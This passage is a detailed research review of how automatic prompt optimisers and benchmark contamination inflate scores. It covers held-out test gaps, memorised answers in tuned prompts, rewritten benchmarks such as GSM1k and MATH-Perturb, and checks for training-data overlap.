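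They also repeated the last two rounds of the hearsay search with GPT-4o mini ten times. In five of the repeats, they showed GPT-5 which answers its last edit had changed, and in the other five they did not. This information reduced churn on the development set from 5.2 to 3.1 items per round but did not improve the final prompts. Validation accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points with the information and 2.4 without it, while test accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points with it and 5.7 without it. All ten repeats used the same first rewrite and the same small sets of items, so they are much weaker evidence than ten separate experiments.

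### When the optimiser reads the test items

Mitra and Mahmud deliberately leaked a test set to measure the effect on the score. They ran an earlier version of the optimiser on the hearsay task, with 30 training items and 64 test items. When they withheld the test items, the score rose from 44 to 47 correct (73.4%). When they gave the optimiser those items as feedback, the score reached 61 correct (95.3%).

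The base model's weights did not change, so the 14 extra correct answers, about 22 percentage points, came from the prompt. The optimiser may have written rules that fitted those 64 cases, or examples that closely resembled them. Either way, the score no longer estimates accuracy on new cases.

In the main experiments, the instructions forbid GPT-5 from reusing the scenario of any item it has seen, even with the names changed. Mitra and Mahmud also searched the final prompts for eight-word sequences from the data, though this search would miss paraphrases. Sixteen of the 19 prompts contained no such sequence, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template with the data.

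### A research agent and 500 unseen tasks

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger test set. The agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report that answers a question and cites its sources. One model call plans the work and writes the report, another does the research, and GEPA tunes the prompts of both. The agent runs on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 rewrites the prompts.

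The score, which the paper calls the reward, runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer gets 0. A correct answer earns points for working links, relevant sources, claims that the sources support, and properly numbered citations. Language models judge relevance and support, and in borderline cases they also help judge correctness.

Lumer and colleagues assigned whole topics to each set, so no training or validation task shares a source article with a test task. The training and validation sets have 24 tasks each, on 12 topics. The test set has 500 tasks on 254 topics.

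In the main run, GEPA tried six rewrites. The validation score rose from 0.672 for the seed prompts to 0.874 for the best rewrite, while the test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The 95% interval for the test gain runs from 0.051 to 0.107. Of the 500 tasks, 287 improved, 147 got worse and 66 stayed the same. Two more runs with different random seeds gave similar results:

| Run | Validation gain | Test gain | Gap |
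|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

All three test gains are clearly above zero, but a paper that reported only the validation score would have exaggerated the first run's improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

### Answers written into the prompt

Lumer and colleagues found that the winning prompts contained sections of "known facts" that listed training questions with their answers and sources. These sections made up 52% of the planning prompt and 39% of the research prompt. Unlike contamination, this prompt-level memorisation does not change the base model's weights, and anyone who reads the prompt can see it.

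The list of training answers could hardly have inflated the validation score, because the training and validation sets share no topics. Lumer and colleagues also tested whether the list helped on questions that it did cover. They ran the seed and winning prompts on the 24 training questions, without further tuning. The winning prompts scored 0.090 higher, about the same as their gain on the unseen test tasks. They then wrote 96 new questions about the same 12 topics. On these, the gain was 0.071 for topics whose answers appeared in the prompt and 0.154 for the other topics.

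The memorised answers therefore seem to have contributed little or nothing. The agent may not have needed them, since it answered 92% of the training questions correctly with either prompt. A list of answers could help much more on a task that the base model often gets wrong. In the hearsay experiment, the score started at 68.8% and rose steeply once the optimiser could read the test items.

Lumer and colleagues also removed the answer lists from the winning prompts and kept the general rules, such as using one citation per claim and checking that the page supports it. On 100 test tasks, the shortened prompts scored 0.731, compared with 0.684 for the seed prompt and 0.767 for the full prompts. The difference between the shortened and full prompts is not statistically significant, but the interval does not rule out a small real loss.

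### Selection on 24 tasks

If memorisation did not cause the gap, selection overfitting is the most likely explanation. Judging by the spread of the test results, a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The largest of six independent errors of that size averages about 0.08, so luck in choosing the winner could account for much of the 0.123 gap. The seed prompts also happened to score slightly lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, which added 0.03 to the gap.

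Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between validation and test scores to a small sample and noisy judges. Their figures suggest that the small sample mattered more. They later re-scored the winning prompts on the same 24 validation tasks, and the component scores they report combine to 0.85. If noise in the judging had caused most of the gap, the second score should have dropped much closer to the test score of 0.781. The winning prompts apparently suited those particular tasks, which a larger validation set would correct for but repeated scoring would not.

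An experiment by Lumer and colleagues also supports this interpretation. They varied the score that GEPA used during tuning and tested the resulting prompts on 120 unseen tasks, with two runs for each version.

| Score and feedback during tuning | Validation gain | Test gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed score, separate comments on each part | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| Score with only three levels, separate comments | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
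| Detailed score averaged over three judgings, separate comments | 0.109 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| One overall number, no separate comments | 0.040 | −0.021 | 0.061 |

Judging everything three times did not reduce the gap between tuning and held-out scores. Removing the comments made a bigger difference. The comments identify specific errors, such as a failed link or a source that does not support a claim, and the optimiser can write rules to prevent them. Without comments, it has only an overall score, which does not show what went wrong.

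The average change of −0.021 without comments comes entirely from one of the two runs, since the other found no improvement and kept the seed prompts. The run with the loss must have scored about 0.04 below the seed, which could be chance on 120 tasks. The results support the claim that tuning without comments brought no gain, but they don't show that it did harm.

### MATH and HotpotQA

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested GEPA and another optimiser, SkillOpt, with two models on MATH and HotpotQA, two suites that optimisers commonly use. Both GEPA runs on MATH also improved the test score. On HotpotQA, one SkillOpt run gained 15.6 points on the items used for selection but lost 3.2 F1 points on the test set.

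In a pilot on HotpotQA, the researchers started from a carefully hand-written prompt. GEPA tried ten candidates over almost ten hours and returned the original prompt, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its own proposed edits. For the main study, the researchers switched to minimal seed prompts, which leave an optimiser more to improve, so gains from these prompts partly reflect how bare they were.

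### Tuning on very few examples

The largest reported loss on mathematics is in *MAGE* (Singh, 2026). Singh re-implemented GEPA and used it to tune prompts for GPT-4o mini on 30 multi-step arithmetic problems from GSM8K-Hard. On 50 test problems, the tuned prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs, while the untuned seed prompt scored 62.4%. A fixed prompt that asked for structured step-by-step working scored 70.0%.

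Singh attributes the loss to overfitting on the 30 training problems, but the figures don't fit that explanation well. The seed prompt solved 33.3% of the training problems, and in the one run with a published log, GEPA raised this to 40.0%. A tuned prompt that scores 40% in training and 34% in testing has a small gap. The large gap is between the seed prompt's training and test scores, and tuning can't explain it because the seed prompt hadn't been tuned. The test problems may have been much easier, or the two evaluations may have marked answers differently. If the seed prompt's true score under the tuning set-up was about 33%, GEPA didn't make the prompt worse.

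The log also lists training accuracies of 41.7%, which is impossible with 30 problems that are each marked right or wrong, and Singh notes that these values need checking. On a set of logic puzzles, GEPA's prompts scored 79.2%, the same as the seed prompt. The experiment is a reason to compare every tuned prompt with its seed and with a good fixed prompt, but it's weak evidence that GEPA nearly halves accuracy on arithmetic.

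A fact-checking experiment shows more clearly that scores on a small set can be misleading. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) used a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents, playing a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, to decide whether given evidence supports a claim. Ji tuned their prompts with a method based on GEPA and compared several versions.

| Prompts | Correct on 24 development items | Correct on 120 held-out items |
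|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 64 |
| Rewritten sceptic | 16 | 71 |
| Rewritten subject expert | 16 | 61 |

The two rewrites tied on the development set but differed by ten items, or 8.3 points, on the held-out set. The development set has only 24 items, so a true difference of 8.3 points would amount to two items. The held-out comparison is also limited, because repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points. The rewritten sceptic corrected seven wrong answers and introduced no new errors. This improvement would be statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the seven alternatives that Ji tested. The rewritten sceptic also gained 5.0 points on a second set of 120 items, so some of the improvement is probably real.

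Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, tuned prompts on just six examples per task. Their optimiser replaces one token at a time and tends to accept changes that lower a quantity called the energy:

U(h) = −ln P(h) − Σᵢ ln P(yᵢ | h, xᵢ)

Here h is the prompt, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and correct output of example i. The first term, which also appears in the PAC-Bayes bound, is small when the prompt sounds natural. The second is small when the prompt makes the six correct outputs likely. A prompt with low energy therefore reads naturally and fits the examples, but it may still be inaccurate on other inputs.

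The Membership task asks the model to pick out the animals from a list of words. The starting prompt said to "select words that were either an animal or could be an animal". The tuned version asked for sorted words and mentioned a length of "4-5 characters". Tuning lowered the energy from 324 to 147, but it also lowered test accuracy from 81% to 49%. The optimiser had presumably picked up a pattern in six examples that did not hold for the rest. If the test set has 100 questions, as the whole-number percentages suggest, a 32-point drop is far too large to be sampling noise.

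Membership was the worst of 24 tasks, most of them simple exercises with words or sentences. Accuracy rose on 13 tasks, fell on nine and stayed the same on two, and the average rose from 60.04% to 63.23%. Much of that gain comes from one task, finding the second letter of a word, where accuracy rose from 10% to 63%. That task's starting prompt had drifted towards asking for the second-to-last letter. Without this task, the average gain is about one point.

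### Longer prompts and harder versions of a task

In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used TextGrad to study how prompts become fitted to a particular benchmark. TextGrad is an optimiser that asks a language model to criticise wrong answers and then rewrites the prompt in response. They tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles of the same kind with five or seven. In one type of puzzle, the model works out the order of objects from clues, and in the other it tracks objects as people swap them.

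On new three-object puzzles, TextGrad raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.2% on the ordering task and from 84.5% to 89.8% on the swapping task. On the seven-object versions, Fu and colleagues followed the prompts as they grew:

| Tuning step | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length in tokens | 41 | 246 | 264 | 289 | 351 |
| Accuracy on seven-object puzzles | 42.0% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 43.2% | 39.8% |

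The gain held on unseen three-object puzzles but not on longer ones. Fu and colleagues tuned the prompts with Qwen2.5-7B but ran the seven-object puzzles on two other models. The loss on those puzzles is small, and some of the lost benefit may come from the change of model instead of the harder puzzles.

The TextReg optimiser discards criticism that applies only to particular examples and asks for a shorter or more general prompt when a rewrite grows too long or too narrow. Its prompts averaged 60.2% across four models and the four harder puzzle sets, compared with 53.2% for both TextGrad's prompts and an untuned prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Adding a plain length penalty to TextGrad raised its average to only 55.5%, so long prompts are only part of the problem. Giving TextGrad about as many model calls as TextReg raised it to 57.9%, so roughly two thirds of TextReg's advantage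 could come from making more model calls during the search.

Fu and colleagues also tuned prompts on GSM8K and tested them on two other sets of school word problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. TextGrad's prompts scored within about a point of the untuned prompt for three of the four models, but for the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-Mini, its prompt lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 80.6% on SVAMP and from 97.0% to 86.8% on MultiArith.

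### What validation adds

TextGrad is named by analogy with neural network training, in which a numerical gradient shows how to change the network's weights to reduce its error. TextGrad's written criticism is supposed to do the same for a prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the analogy by giving the optimiser wrong reference answers, which should make the prompt worse if the criticism works like a gradient.

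Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions from GPQA, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operators. Each search used 30 training questions. Across 30 searches per setting without validation, prompts tuned on wrong answers did not score significantly worse than prompts tuned on correct ones on any of the three tasks, though the experiment could have missed a small loss. Melcer and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly teaches general habits that don't depend on the answer to any one question, such as writing out the reasoning or keeping the answer short enough.

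They also compared searches that always keep the newest prompt with searches that test three rewrites on 50 validation questions and keep the best one only if it beats the current prompt. Validation did not significantly improve results on any task, but there were only five searches per validated setting, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit.

In a further experiment, a second model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the optimiser used this feedback instead of the reference answers. On the logic puzzles, searches without validation did worse than those that used the reference answers (p = 0.0010), and adding validation clearly improved the results (p < 0.0001). On the other two tasks, validation again made no significant difference. Validation may have helped on the puzzles by rejecting rewrites based on poor feedback, but the validated searches also had three rewrites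 to choose from at each step, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

The experiments differ too much to average, but their sample sizes explain a good deal of the disagreement.

| Experiment | Mathematics? | Items used for tuning or selection | Test items | Change on those items | Change on test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra and Mahmud, 17 prompts | partly | 14 to 32 | 30 to 66 | +7.9 points | +5.2 points |
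| Mitra and Mahmud, AIME prompt | yes | 32 | 30 | +6.2 points | −3.3 points |
| Lumer and colleagues, mean of three runs | no | 24 | 500 | +0.213 | +0.107 |
| Singh, GEPA on arithmetic | yes | 30 | 50 | +6.7 points in one run | −28.4 points, with a doubtful baseline |
| Ji, rewritten subject expert | no | 24 | 120 | +4.2 points | −2.5 points |
| Zhou and Ou, Membership | no | 6 | about 100 | energy more than halved | −32 points |

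Lumer and colleagues provide the best evidence that selection inflates tuning scores. The gap was a little under two standard errors in their main run and positive in all three runs. The average gap in Mitra and Mahmud's study is only 1.4 standard errors, and the reversals on AIME and in Ji's experiment involve a handful of items. The loss on Membership is too large to be luck on the test set, but Zhou and Ou tuned on so few examples that it is weak evidence about searches that use dozens of examples.

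Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops overstated accepted changes by 9.1 points with 16 items and by 3.2 points with 64. Most of Mitra and Mahmud's validation sets were between those sizes, but their average gap was only 2.7 points. They chose among at most three rewrites and did not require any of them to beat the seed, which leaves less room for luck to inflate the winning score.

A study with more validation items found hardly any gap between tuning and held-out scores. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes an automatic search for prompts that extract information from hospital discharge summaries. The search used 150 notes, and the researchers checked the final prompts once on 150 others. The gap was small for all three prompts, and scores fell only slightly on samples of 1,000 and 5,000 notes. The scores measure agreement between outputs, not correctness,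 so they aren't directly comparable with accuracy on a math or coding benchmark.

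## Newly written versions of old tests

A held-out test set cannot reveal contamination if it comes from the same published benchmark as the validation set. Researchers therefore write new items using the original benchmark's method and run the same systems on both versions. A system that relies on having seen the old items should do worse on the new ones.

A model will also do worse on the new version if its items are harder, and small drops can occur by chance. Much of the work of writing a new version therefore goes into matching the original's difficulty, and most disputes are about whether the match is close enough.

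### A second GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) copied GSM8K in this way to make GSM1k. They worked at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, and spent about $180,000 on the new set.

1. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of solution steps. They could use only the four basic arithmetic operations and no language model.
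2. Reviewers checked each problem, and other annotators solved it without seeing the answer. If the two answers differed, the team discarded the problem. This left 1,419 of the original 2,108.
3. A separate quality audit reduced the set to 1,375.
4. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the team removed 170 more to match the sizes.

The team then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people also solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K, or slightly easier. With so few people, however, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 problems, so the timed test could have missed a small difference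 in difficulty in either direction.

The results cover 63 models. The standard prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. A second prompt used examples from elsewhere and a different answer format. The table shows some of the scores. A negative drop means the model did better on GSM1k.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
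| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium 128k | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error of the drop is about two points. The published p-values are labeled "two-tailed" but fit a one-tailed test. In a two-tailed test at the 5% level, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k and two did significantly better. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant drops, so some of the drops must be real.

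Nearly all models in Microsoft's Phi family and the Mistral family scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern less strongly.

The size of a drop also depends on the prompt. With the second prompt, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and DeepSeek-Math went from doing better on GSM1k than on GSM8K to doing clearly worse. DeepSeek-Math's GSM8K score rose from 18.7% to 76.0%, presumably because the first prompt made it give answers in a form that the scoring script could not read. An optimiser that rewrites the prompt could therefore change the measured drop.

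### Why the strongest models did not drop

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and the other leading models of early 2024 scored about the same on both sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models may have been more careful to keep benchmark items out of the training data, or that the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the items made little difference. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

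A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a model can solve a share a of new problems and has memorised a share m of the old ones, regardless of their difficulty. Memorisation only helps on problems that the model would otherwise fail, so the drop is

(1 − a) × m

If a model has memorised a tenth of the old test's items, its score drops by 5 points on the new version if it solves half of new problems, but by only 0.7 points if it solves 93% of them. A small drop in a strong model is therefore weak evidence that its training data did not contain the old items.

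The models with large drops could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half of the GSM1k problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### The link with GSM8K's text

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it saw in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test problems, using

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍before i₎)

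where xᵢ is each token of a problem and c is the number of characters. Dividing by c allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was fairly weak, at 0.36 (p = 0.03). (This figure appears as r² in the paper's abstract but as the correlation itself in its analysis.) Some models did not fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and lost hardly any accuracy, although their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data.

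Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked items are only part of the explanation. Developers may also collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or save several versions of a model during training and release the one with the best GSM8K score. The second practice is a form of selection overfitting in which developers choose among model versions instead of prompts.

### GSM1k since 2024

These results describe models that are now more than two years old. Scale AI later published GSM1k scores for newer models on its *Math* leaderboard, which it retired in January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came top with 96.6%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.6%. The leaderboard has no matching GSM8K scores, so it does not show whether these models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

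The leaderboard shows how much scores depend on the marking method. Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% there, where people picked out each model's final answer by hand, but 82.4% on the same benchmark with the paper's automatic marking. This gap of nearly 13 points is larger than any drop in the study. If a model's final answers are equally hard to extract on both sets, the effect largely cancels out of the comparison. Otherwise, it can create an apparent drop or hide a real one.

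Scale AI originally kept the problems private. They are now in a public dataset, Scale AI's *gsm1k*, so recent models may have seen them.

### Changing the numbers and names

Writing a thousand new problems is expensive, so many researchers alter existing ones instead. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions, then tested 25 models. Scores were consistently lower than on the 100 originals, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models did not really reason.

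Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, disputed this after re-running 20 of the models. The new set's 5,000 questions come from only 100 templates, and the 50 versions of each question are not independent tests. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, and they measured the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. Only eight of the 20 models then showed a significant change.

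Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, although the original study had reported no significant increase in the range. Once they allowed for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Changing the wording and format of the worked examples also removed the effect in five. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

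A drop can be real even if it is not statistically significant. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of the 100 original questions, the standard error of its score on them is 4 points, however many altered versions it also answers, so the re-test could easily miss drops of 3 or 4 points. The re-test shows that *GSM-Symbolic* claimed too much about models in general, but some of the 12 other models may still have memorised a few items.

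*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts reasoning mistakes separately from calculation mistakes, which mostly keeps larger numbers from distorting the comparison. When the numbers in GSM8K questions changed only slightly, Gemma 2 2B made reasoning errors on 6% more questions and Mistral 7B on 4% more. The increase was about 1 point for GPT-4o, while Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini made fewer reasoning errors than on the original questions. These results fit memorisation in a few models better than a general failure to reason.

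*GSM-Symbolic* also added clauses to its questions, and accuracy fell and varied more between versions. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. Longer or more distracting questions are harder, though, so even a drop that large is poor evidence of memorisation. The 2026 study applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 questions. Distracting context made accuracy collapse in only one model, GPT-4o mini.

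### Small changes that need a new method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still solves the simple version, while the hard version looks almost the same as the original but needs a different method. Twelve annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds made the changes, and a second person checked every answer.

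| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The hard problems need deeper mathematics, so the scores in the last column don't show how much memorisation contributed. To look for it, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit together is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and each must sit next to the person who speaks before or after them. The answer is 1/36, but Claude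 sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

The simple version gives clearer evidence because 164 of the problems came from MATH's published training set, which developers are allowed to train on, and 115 came from its test set, which they are not. After a simple change to the training-set problems, MetaMath's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 45.1% to 35.4%. Both models did slightly better on the test-set problems after the change. If the changes had just made the problems harder, scores should have fallen in both groups. These two models had evidently learned many of the training problems, and the change removed that advantage.

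Most of the other models scored about the same on both versions of the test problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 67.0% to 60.0%, a difference of only eight problems.

### Rewritten problems with wrong answers

Language models can now rewrite whole benchmarks automatically, but the new versions can contain wrong reference answers, as the original suites did. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked three existing rewriting methods and found that only 80% to 87% of the reference answers were correct for rewritten MATH problems, and 87% to 95% for GSM8K. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore appear to drop by as much as 20 points on MATH.

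The paper's own method keeps a rewritten problem only if it can prove the answer. One language model rewrites the problem, another translates it into the formal language Lean, and a third searches for a proof, which Lean then checks. The translation into Lean could be wrong, so a language model compares it with the rewritten problem three times and rejects any mismatch. The method produced a usable problem for 88% of the GSM8K items and 59% of the MATH items, and failed more often on hard problems.

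On these checked versions of MATH problems, many small models still lost accuracy. Qwen2 1.5B dropped by 21.1 points on the easiest level, and Llama 3.2 3B dropped on every level, by up to 15.1 points. Other models improved, often because the rewriting had clarified a confusing problem. Wrong answers therefore explain only some of the earlier drops. The tests covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters.

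Larger, more recent models also lose accuracy on altered programming tasks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original version to 62.5% on the changed one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may be harder as well as unfamiliar, and these scores alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

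*Excess Separability* (2026) proposes checking how well the old and new items match before testing any models. The check uses a simple classifier to try to tell the two sets apart by surface features. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the sets match on those features. If it succeeds, the features it relies on show where the sets differ, and any drop in scores should be interpreted more cautiously. The paper points out that even the score drops on GSM1k could come from imperfect matching, or from models having adapted to GSM8K's conventions without memorising its items.

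### Problems published after training ended

Contest problems are dated, so researchers can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. Roberts and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-4 with problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. GPT-4 was more likely to solve problems from before the training cutoff if they appeared often on GitHub, but this link disappeared for later problems. Difficulty alone would not explain the change.

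LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to many models. Jain and colleagues collected 612 problems published on three contest sites between May 2023 and August 2024. On the LeetCode problems, DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of those from May 2023 but about 0% of those from September, the month the model was released. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones.

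DeepSeek's instruction-tuned model scored lower on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o on those published after November 2023, each close to the model's own release or cutoff date. If LeetCode's problems had become harder, all models should have dropped at the same time. Scores on another site, AtCoder, stayed fairly steady throughout. DeepSeek's training data may have included LeetCode solutions but few from AtCoder. Each two-month period has only about 40 LeetCode problems, so the standard error is around 8 points at 50% accuracy, and small changes between periods are weak evidence of a real difference.

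Balunović and colleagues (2025) compared AIME results from different years in *MathArena*, which tests models on mathematics contests soon after they take place. They found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. Someone who tunes a pipeline on AIME exams from 2024 or earlier may therefore be selecting prompts partly for how well they help the model recall memorized answers.

Jain and colleagues also compared 52 models on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench's easy problems, and found a correlation of 0.72. Base models and closed models scored about the same on both, but many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ and much worse on LiveCodeBench. For example, DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems.

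This pattern could come from memorised items or from training on many short Python exercises that resemble HumanEval, which would be benchmark-specific fit at the model level. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because LiveCodeBench's problems differ from HumanEval's in style as well as date.

### Image recognition and Kaggle

Image recognition researchers worried about overused test sets long before language models became popular. Thousands of papers had reported results on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both by following the original instructions. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

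The ranking of the models hardly changed, however, and the newer models lost less accuracy than the older ones. Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and each point on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. If years of selection had fitted the newest models to the old test images, those models should have lost more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reusing the old ones had done little damage.

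Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion from more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where participants compete to build the most accurate model. Participants see their score on one part of the test data during a competition, and are ranked at the end by their score on another part. The two scores usually agreed closely, even though many participants had submitted repeatedly.

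The rankings could persist because harder images lower every model's score by a similar amount, so the better models still score higher. Models also share mistakes, which makes it less likely that one ranks first by luck.

Some models ranked differently on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Math-Shepherd was 2.4 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K but 7 points behind on GSM1k. Training data probably explains the contrast with image recognition, since image researchers generally kept test pictures out of training, while language models are trained on web pages that may include the benchmark.

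The size of the test sets also matters. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 points, and the best score among 100 equally good models would overstate accuracy by only about 0.75 points. With 33 validation items and 50% accuracy, the overstatement was almost 22 points. The image studies are reassuring about large test sets but provide little evidence about the small validation sets used in pipeline searches.

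An optimiser can also adapt much faster than a research field, and it may read the items it failed, whereas an image researcher might spend weeks on a new model and then see only its test score. However, a short prompt can store far less about particular items than the weights of an image classifier can.

### Running a tuned pipeline on new items

Almost all these studies compare models, and a model's drop does not reveal how much of a pipeline's gain is real. For that, researchers need to run both the untuned seed and the tuned pipeline on the old test items and on the new ones. The inflation in the gain is then

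(tuned − seed on old items) − (tuned − seed on new items)

Suppose the seed pipeline scores 80% on the old items and 74% on the new ones, while the tuned pipeline scores 86% and 79%. Tuning adds 6 points on the old items and 5 on the new, so only 1 point of the gain failed to carry over. The seed's 6-point drop may come from memorisation or harder items, but it affects both pipelines and mostly cancels out when they are compared. It doesn't cancel completely because a better prompt can help more or less on harder items.

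The ADAS experiments come close to this design, with GSM-Hard as the altered version of GSM8K. The agent tuned on MGSM solved 59% more problems than the best hand-designed agent on GSM8K and 73% more on GSM-Hard, so its advantage did not depend on GSM8K's particular numbers. By contrast, TextGrad's prompts improved results on Fu and colleagues' three-object puzzles but not on the seven-object versions.

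Including worked examples in a pipeline's prompts can hurt its performance on altered problems. Huang and colleagues found that putting the original MATH problem and its solution in the prompt could make a model worse at the hard version, because it copied the old method despite the change. An optimiser that picks its demonstrations from a benchmark could have the same effect, which would not show up on the benchmark's own test set if the old methods still work there.

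## Evidence that models have seen the test items

When a model does worse on a new version of a benchmark, it may have seen the old items, or the new ones may be harder. Researchers can get more direct evidence of exposure by searching the model's training data for the old items or testing whether the model can recall them. These checks require different kinds of access, and each misses some leaks.

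| Check | Needs | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | the training data | paraphrases and rewritten code |
| Paraphrase matching | the training data and a lot of computing | paraphrases that rank too low in the search |
| Likelihood of an item | the model's token probabilities | most text that the model saw only once |
| Published order against shuffled order | token probabilities, and a file whose order is arbitrary | paraphrases, reordered copies, files seen only once or twice |
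| Completing a truncated item | only the model's replies | items that the model learned from but can't recite |

### Text overlap

The simplest check looks for text that an item shares with the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, according to Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. A word-based check goes roughly like this:

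1. Remove punctuation and capital letters from the item and the training data.
2. List every run of 13 consecutive words in the item.
3. Search the training data for each run.
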